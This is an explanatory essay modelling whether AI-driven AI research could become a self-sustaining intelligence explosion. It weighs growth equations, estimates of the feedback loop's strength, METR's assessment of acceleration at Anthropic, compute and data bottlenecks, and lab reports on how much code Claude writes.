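Whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining depends on how much each better system adds to research, not just on money. If it adds enough, progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips; otherwise, companies will have to keep adding both to maintain their pace. Economists can state exactly how much is enough, but estimates of how much today's systems add differ several-fold.

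### How research effort becomes progress

In the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, A grows exponentially when r is 1 and becomes infinite in finite time when r is greater than 1. Choosing a value for r therefore determines the outcome, so economists try to derive r from how research works.

For AI, they usually let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find ways to train a model to a given capability with less computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms made it 700 times cheaper in 2026 than in 2019 to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its basic training task, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year.

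Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth halves each time A doubles.

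With a fixed number of researchers, r equals 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress fades. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. Ord explains that progress does not fade in Jones's original model because better technology supports a larger population, which supplies more researchers.

The growth rate of A, δL<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>, stays constant only when growth in the workforce offsets the rising difficulty of research. This happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by that of L is then λ/β. Economists call this ratio the return to research, and they can estimate it from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

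The return can be above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues report a three-million-fold gain in density from an eighteenfold increase in research effort, which gives a return of about 5.

### When the researchers are programs

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research. The same chips can run more copies as efficiency rises, so the amount of research labour is CA, where C is the computing power available for running them. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

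dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If C stays fixed, this is the original growth equation with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Replacing people with programs has raised the exponent by λ. The exponent is now above 1 when λ is larger than β, or equivalently, when the return to research is above 1. The table shows the three possible outcomes when λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Outcome | β | Return to research (λ/β) | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
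|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17 months | 23 years |
| Steady | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Accelerating | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 10 months | 11 weeks |

In the last row, A would become infinite after about 6.3 years if the equation held forever. The return to research determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. The return is also 2 when λ is 1 and β is 0.5, but r is then 1.5 and the tenth doubling takes about 16 days.

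The substitution involves some strong assumptions. Jones's L counts people, and the model treats each AI copy as a researcher who can do every part of the job. It also assumes that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to run a model as much as they reduce the computing needed to train it. Ord points out that this models a "labour explosion", since the number of researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on improving their intelligence. But the model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, and including that could weaken the loop.

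Full automation could also make research suddenly faster without making it keep accelerating. A company's research might become five times as fast overnight and then slow down every year after that. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses one parameter to set how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, and another, the return to software research, to determine whether the pace then rises or falls.

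### Estimates from the history of software

The return to research in software is hard to measure because nobody has kept a long record comparable to the one for chips. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published a survey of methods for estimating how research effort produces ideas. A year later, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, compared the rate of progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort.

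According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies estimate that past software progress alone would not make further progress accelerate. In Jones's equation, this means that β is above 0 and that progress would slow under a fixed workforce. With a workforce of programs, the outcome depends on whether β is also smaller than λ, which this finding doesn't establish. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, which amounts to judging that β is probably smaller than λ.

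The result can change considerably depending on what counts as effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles. If only researchers count as effort, the return is about 1.6. But suppose the researchers' computing also grew 3.3-fold, roughly the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips. If computing mattered as much as the researchers did, the return would be only about 1.2, because some of the progress attributed to the researchers would have come from their computers.

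### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so the equation with CA describes a possible future. Cunningham and colleagues have a more general condition, which also applies while people do much of the work. They consider a loop in which a more efficient algorithm makes the next model more capable, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces further gains in efficiency.

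Let c be the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. The condition then follows in five steps:

1. Efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent.
2. The higher level of A changes the speed of discovery, dA/dt, by 1 − β per cent, as in Jones's equation.
3. Capability rises by c per cent, so research effort rises by s × c per cent. This raises the speed of discovery by a further λ × s × c per cent.
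4. The growth rate of A rises only if the speed of discovery has gone up by more than A itself. This requires 1 − β + λsc to be greater than 1.
5. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives (λ/β) × s × c > 1.

Without more outside inputs, growth therefore accelerates only if the return to research, the response of effort to capability and the response of capability to efficiency multiply to more than 1. If the product is exactly 1, growth stays steady, and if it is below 1, growth fades unless those inputs keep rising. The fully automated model is the special case in which the two responses multiply to 1 (s × c = 1), because 1 per cent more efficiency gives exactly 1 per cent more AI labour.

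The product corresponds to the average number of new neutrons in Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction. Because the three links are multiplied together, one weak link can stop the acceleration even if the other two are strong.

### Working the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate two of the three terms and then ask how large the third would have to be.

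They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, on the estimate they use, and the staff of leading AI companies and the stock of chips have also each grown about threefold a year. They put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, based on how the scores of past models rose with the computing used to train them. They define capability as e raised to the power of the index score, so a response of 6.5 means each extra point takes about 15 per cent more computing. Doubling efficiency is much like doubling the number of chips, so each point should also take about 15 per cent more efficiency.

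With a return to research of 1, the 15 per cent rise in efficiency needed for one more point takes 15 per cent more research effort. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15 per cent more productive to produce the next point. In the formula, 1 × s × 6.5 exceeds 1 when s is above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

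Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per point from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies had not then shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known study found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent per point.

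Multiplying 1, 0.09 and 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.59. (Using logarithms throughout is slightly more exact and gives 0.56.) The loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

### A loop that speeds progress up without running away

A loop strength of 0.59 still makes a large difference. Suppose hiring and chip purchases alone would raise efficiency by 10 per cent. The better models that result add another 5.9 per cent, which leads to a further 3.5 per cent, then 2.1 and so on, for a total of about 24 per cent. A loop of strength x multiplies the steady rate of progress by 1/(1 − x), which is about 2.4 when x is 0.59. Efficiency that would otherwise triple every year would triple about every five months.

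If companies stopped adding staff and chips, this faster growth rate would fall year by year. It also takes time to reach the full multiple, because each round of improvements has to be built into a working model before it can help produce the next.

The multiple rises steeply as the loop gets stronger, from 5 at a strength of 0.8 to 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. AI research could therefore become ten times as fast without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. For anyone worried about how quickly society can adapt, loops of 0.9 and 1.1 might look much the same for years, although only the first would slow down if investment stopped.

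### How far each number could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues rightly call their calibration very rough, because the figure of 1 for the return to research comes from two growth rates that researchers can only estimate. The table changes only those two rates and keeps the 9 per cent and the 6.5 fixed.

| Annual growth of algorithmic efficiency | Annual growth of research effort | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
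|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 0.59 |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The efficiency estimates in the first four rows come from research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Some cover only the initial training on text, while the estimate of 10 times covers every stage of training, so they don't measure quite the same thing. But if the highest estimate is right, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

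The last row is hypothetical, but effort may well be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this figure out because nobody outside the company knows the starting share.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports more recent work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, as the example of chips shows.

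The response of research effort to capability is the least certain of the three terms. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. In a note, Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses Anthropic's code output to estimate the gain (Kwa, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. This condition matters because AI systems can easily write long-winded code.

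The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on how much the next point would add. Early coding agents may have contributed almost nothing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

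METR's later interviews and informal polls at Anthropic appear to show a further rise. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these answers are accurate, the doubling would meet the condition as long as the new model scored less than about 4.5 points above the old one. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

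Research spending gives another way to estimate this term. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a one-point gain on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers indicates how much this helps, because companies that spend sensibly put more money into the inputs that contribute more. If a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, AI researchers would have to account for about half of research spending for the loop to reach 1. If it is worth only 15 per cent more, the loop would fall just short of 1 even if they accounted for all of it. AI companies don't publish this share, and the 15 to 30 per cent range combines older studies of different tasks and models.

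The figure of 6.5 is the best measured, but it describes the effect of computing, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has the same effect. Recent research undermines this assumption. Algorithms for the initial stage of training seem to have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some improvements may help only developers who also have more computing. In an extreme case, an AI system might discover an algorithm that needs 100 times as many chips as anyone owns. Efficiency would rise in theory, but no one would have a more capable model until they had bought the chips.

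All three numbers could also change as progress continues. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Reducing the computing for that process to a tenth cuts the total by 45 per cent, but eliminating it entirely would cut the total by only 50. Other improvements soon reach a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which the loop's strength exceeds 1 for a while and then declines. Even a reliable measurement above 1 would therefore not show that an acceleration would last.

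### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in a guest post in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues published the same month imply that it would need to be only 1.7 times as strong.

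The two estimates conflict less than they appear to. Cunningham and colleagues chose a productivity gain they thought was too high, to show that the loop would fall short even then. They also applied it to all of research, while noting that labour is only part of what research needs. If people do their share of the work four times as fast but experiments still use the same amount of computing, the company doesn't get four times as much research. The next table shows what happens when either choice changes, with the return to research still at 1 and the response of capability at 6.5. In the last two rows, labour counts for a third of research effort, based on an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model.

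| Gain in productivity over 16 index points | Gain in research effort per point | Strength of the loop | How many times as strong it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times, for all of research | 9.0% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 2 times, for all of research | 4.4% | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 times, for all of research | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7 |
| 4 times, for labour only | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5 |
| 2 times, for labour only | 1.5% | 0.09 | 11 |

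A lower estimate of how much AI helps, or a smaller role for labour, is enough on its own to produce a gap like Naam's. His range is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence available in September. If the return to research is about 1, Cunningham and colleagues' 1.7 is closer to the smallest gap that the same evidence allows.

The evidence Naam emphasizes is less relevant to the size of the gap. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research, in which models working without help succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. This shows that AI is far from running a research programme alone. But the strength of the loop depends on how much work AI saves, and a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day's work.

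Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He expects AI to become superhuman in areas where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. He doubts that such gains would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

### A check against the pace at Anthropic

A feedback loop of a given strength multiplies progress by a predictable amount, so an observed speed-up can be used to check these calculations. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about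 80 per cent of the acceleration.

If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by 1.8. In the simple model, this requires a loop of about 0.44. The ends of METR's range correspond to about 0.19 and 0.62. These figures assume that AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace, that the return to research is 1, and that the loop has had time to take full effect. The central figure falls between Naam's estimate and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. The low end is within Naam's range, the high end is slightly above the calibration, and all three are below 1.

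The last assumption is the most doubtful, because AI's contribution has been growing. A single measurement showing that a company's progress had doubled in speed would look the same whether the company had levelled off or was on its way to a tenfold speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias), mentions the opposite reading, that the doubling was a one-time jump, and notes that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

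Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the further objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration. But companies also use computing to run experiments and AI researchers, and if spending on both had risen sharply, it would explain some of the acceleration without the loop.

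## Whether experiments, chips and training time set the pace

The strength of a feedback loop measures how much one improvement adds to the next, but not how long the next one takes. A company whose loop is well above the self-sustaining level could still wait three months for each training run, or years for a new kind of chip. The power-law equation for AI research leaves out these waits because it treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain immediately produced further gains.

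### Generation time

Ord replaces the continuous equation with a series of steps. He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations and chain reactions. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the noise gets louder in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but it is much less suitable when each step takes months or years.

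Suppose each generation of AI adds the square of its own capability, so that A becomes A + A<sup>2</sup>. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The continuous version, dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, becomes infinite after one unit of time, but the stepwise version stays finite after any finite number of generations because each adds a finite amount. A singularity would need infinitely many generations before some date, so the generations would have to keep getting shorter.

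Ord's theorem states how much shorter. Let T<sub>n</sub> be the time that generation n takes, and ΔA<sub>n</sub> the capability that it adds. A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total: ΣT<sub>n</sub> < ∞.
- The gains add up to an infinite total: ΣΔA<sub>n</sub> = ∞.

The proof considers three cases. If the times have no finite total, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A has a ceiling. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, and together they take A past every level. The result also avoids some disputes about how to measure intelligence, because the logarithm of A grows without limit whenever A does, so if either becomes infinite, both do so on the same date.

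If generations shorten too slowly, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain in each generation. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, have a total that grows without limit. Ord combines this sequence with a system that multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup> in each generation. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after four generations, or about two years, yet it never becomes infinite. He then considers generations that take 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and add only 1/n to A. In this case A becomes infinite after about 101 years, but it rises by only about 69 in the first 50. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive it would be.

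### Solomonoff's doublings with a minimum time

Ord applies the theorem to the model of ever-faster computers from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The model meets both conditions because the doublings in speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, which adds up to four years, and speed grows without limit.

The times don't have to halve for their total to be finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how quickly the machines have to improve. If the nth generation is n<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite and there is no singularity.

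Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers need that long to build and test the next machines. The first four doublings take as long as before, and every later one takes three months. The table compares the resulting speeds, starting from 1, with those for other minimum times.

| Years from the start | No feedback: every doubling takes 2 years | Minimum of 1 year | Minimum of 3 months | No minimum |
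|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | Infinite |
| 6 | 8 | 32 | 8,192 | No value |
| 10 | 32 | 512 | About 540 million | No value |

With the three-month minimum, growth settles into an exponential that multiplies speed by 16 every year, so there is no singularity. The minimum makes no difference until the fifth doubling. Before then, nobody measuring only the computers' speed could tell that the doubling time was about to stop falling.

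Each generation in this example only doubles the speed. If the gains grew, as in the A + A<sup>2</sup> example, five generations of three months each would bring a 3.3-million-fold improvement in 15 months. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth, but progress is slow only if the minimum is long or the gains are modest. Ord finds it plausible that each generation's gain would be a roughly constant percentage. Progress would then speed up as AI took over the research, continue at a fast exponential rate, and level off near some limit on capability.

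The minimum also depends on what the loop improves. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that organizes its work and gives it tools, in seconds. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to produce a new model, and a successor to the most advanced process for printing circuits on chips would take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because there is a limit to what a better scaffold can achieve with an unchanged model. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for the main stage of training and for the later stage that trains models on problems with checkable answers.

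### When part of the work stays slow

Work that AI cannot speed up can set a minimum time for each generation. If AI removes 90 per cent of the work, as in Thorstad's example of the ten-hour job, the whole job becomes at most ten times faster, so a two-year generation would still take at least about ten weeks. That limit assumes the automated work takes no time. If AI does that work ten times as fast as people, the whole job goes only 5.3 times faster, and the remaining tenth of the work takes up more than half of the time.

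In the 90 per cent example, the limit would rise from ten times to 20 if AI learned to do half of the remaining work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, which is how much research each unit of computing produces, from capability, which determines the share of tasks that only people can do. In its model, better technology improves both. In the example, greater efficiency brings the overall speed-up closer to the limit, but only greater capability raises the limit. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it covers only the human part of the bottleneck.

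The calculation also assumes that research always needs the same amount of each kind of work, which may be too strict for experiments. A researcher with more time to think might find a flaw in an idea without testing it, or design one experiment that replaces three.

### Whether researchers can replace computing

Economists measure this flexibility by the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is zero, research uses researchers and computing in fixed proportions. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing.

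*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means when AI systems do the research and the supply of chips is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires a return to research above 1, as in the model without experiments. If it is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's share of research spending must exceed 1, so a share of one-third requires a return above 3. If it is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

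They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, the price of computing fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies used far more computing per employee. The simplest model gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as buyers do when something is hard to replace. This model gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true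 value is close to zero, a million extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI's research computing cost a third as much as its training computing in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimates would not be affected. But if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one from the model with large experiments, which effectively assumes that the number of experiments stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

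Even the finding that researchers can easily replace computing depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, their estimate of the elasticity of substitution fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that researchers cannot easily replace computing. Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They also cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10 per cent.

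*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that a direct test would be more useful than more evidence of this kind. A company could give its teams random amounts of staff and computing and measure how much each team achieved. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper methods. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

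### How high the ceiling might be

An elasticity slightly below 1 implies a ceiling on the speed-up, but that ceiling could be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the greatest possible speed-up with computing fixed, assuming that labour and computing carry equal weight in research. The table adds the speed-up from a thousandfold increase in labour, using the same formula.

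| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |

On these assumptions, Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate of 0.89 would allow research to become more than 300 times faster. Progress would still slow as research approached the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and extra labour would add little.

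The 0.71 is close to an estimate for American manufacturing, which researchers at Epoch AI had used to argue that a software explosion would soon end. Forethought considers manufacturing a poor guide. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it a thousandfold or more. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. One survey asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the effect of researchers' ability, which the manufacturing data don't cover.

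### Fewer, smaller and better experiments

Forethought's main reply is that as algorithms improve, a fixed stock of chips can run more of the experiments that research needs. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, researchers can train twice as many test models of a given capability. They can also design tests more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early.

Efficiency gains don't let researchers run more experiments if those experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, because companies tend to use the gains to build more capable models. Forethought answers that the world can run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold. At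 those rates, the number of experiments of leading size that the world could run falls by a sixth to a third each year. Continued progress despite this decline is good evidence against an elasticity near zero for the world as a whole. It is weaker evidence about individual companies, because the leading ones may have bought a growing share of the chips.

Small experiments could replace large ones if their results also held for full-size models. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth as large as the leading ones, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this makes research faster without changing whether it keeps accelerating. To change that, AI systems would have to learn from ever smaller tests.

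Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research that makes this look difficult. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly those that take the most computing to discover and confirm. A company that relied on small tests would then find many improvements but miss the most valuable. But this finding concerns research done by people, and better researchers might learn to recognize a promising large-scale method from weaker signs.

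Forethought concludes that computing power probably wouldn't hold back an explosion until its late stages. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, 100,000-fold within a year. At recent growth rates, that would take four to five years. In a separate study of the size of a software explosion, Forethought gives about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates rest largely on judgement, because nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to rule out a ceiling of either ten or a thousand times the present pace.

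### Human judgement and data

Even with plenty of computing power, the need for human judgement could slow research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI agents that can run experiments but lack "taste", the ability to judge which problems are worth working on. More agents would then produce more results for the same few people to assess. The evidence on AI's taste is mixed. In one study they cite, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers, but another found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. An idea that reviewers rate highly may also fail when tested, so ratings of proposals probably overstate how much human judgement AI can replace.

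Training data could be another limit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, AI systems that invent better algorithms may gain little without better material to train on. Filtering out low-quality text appears to give a one-time boost, but companies could keep producing data for later stages of training, and AI could help by designing new practice problems. Other researchers argue that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious. Ord points out that existing data contain little about many fields, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words, so even a very capable system might be unable to learn some skills, however much thinking it does.

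### Growth spurts

AI will probably speed up some parts of training much more than others, and this unevenness causes the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Their example has two processes that use equal amounts of computing. Suppose AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Before that change, a 1 per cent improvement in that process would have reduced total computing by about half of one per cent. Afterwards, the process uses only an eleventh of the remaining computing, so another 1 per cent improvement saves less than a tenth of one per cent. A loop that began with a strength of 2 would now be at about 0.36, even though AI was still just as good at improving that process.

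Another spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the other process. Progress might therefore come in bursts, with slower periods while AI systems or people worked on the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently or getting better answers out of it. They expect smaller gains in the design of new neural networks, because testing a design properly takes a lot of resources.

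### Chips and power

More chips would ease several of these bottlenecks at once by allowing larger training runs, more experiments and more AI systems working as researchers. A company with a fixed stock must divide its chips among these uses. If it uses half of them to run AI researchers, it has only the other half for testing their ideas, training new models and serving customers.

The stock of AI chips now doubles about every seven months. The largest training runs can't grow faster than that forever, so their growth will eventually have to slow unless chip production speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on expansion. They also cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled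 $85 billion worth of projects in three years. That $85 billion is less than an eighth of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone, so cancellations are not yet close to stopping the expansion.

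## What AI laboratories report about AI doing AI research

Most of the evidence on how much AI research AI already does comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep the records, choose what to publish and sell the systems they describe. Much of this evidence concerns how much code AI writes or how well AI performs set tasks. Far less of it concerns whether the models are improving faster.

### How much code Claude writes

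According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Claude's share of the code depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders earlier put it at 90 per cent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is probably an underestimate for merged code, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated. A rough calculation supports this. Merged code per person has risen eightfold, so if Claude wrote four-fifths of it in the second quarter of 2026, the other fifth would be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be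 typing more than they did then, because they now mostly direct and review Claude's work.

Neither number measures how much faster the engineers work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a gain in speed, since AI could write most of the code while adding only slightly to the total. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The amount of code has grown elsewhere too, though few people would say that software has improved in proportion. GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, but by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the earlier rate.

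Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's services to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would not have assigned someone to the job for that long, so Claude did not save the company four years of work. The fixes also may not have improved the next model.

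In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median reported gain in productivity was fourfold, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in a similar survey that Anthropic cited in a February 2026 risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

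### Research with a score to improve

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

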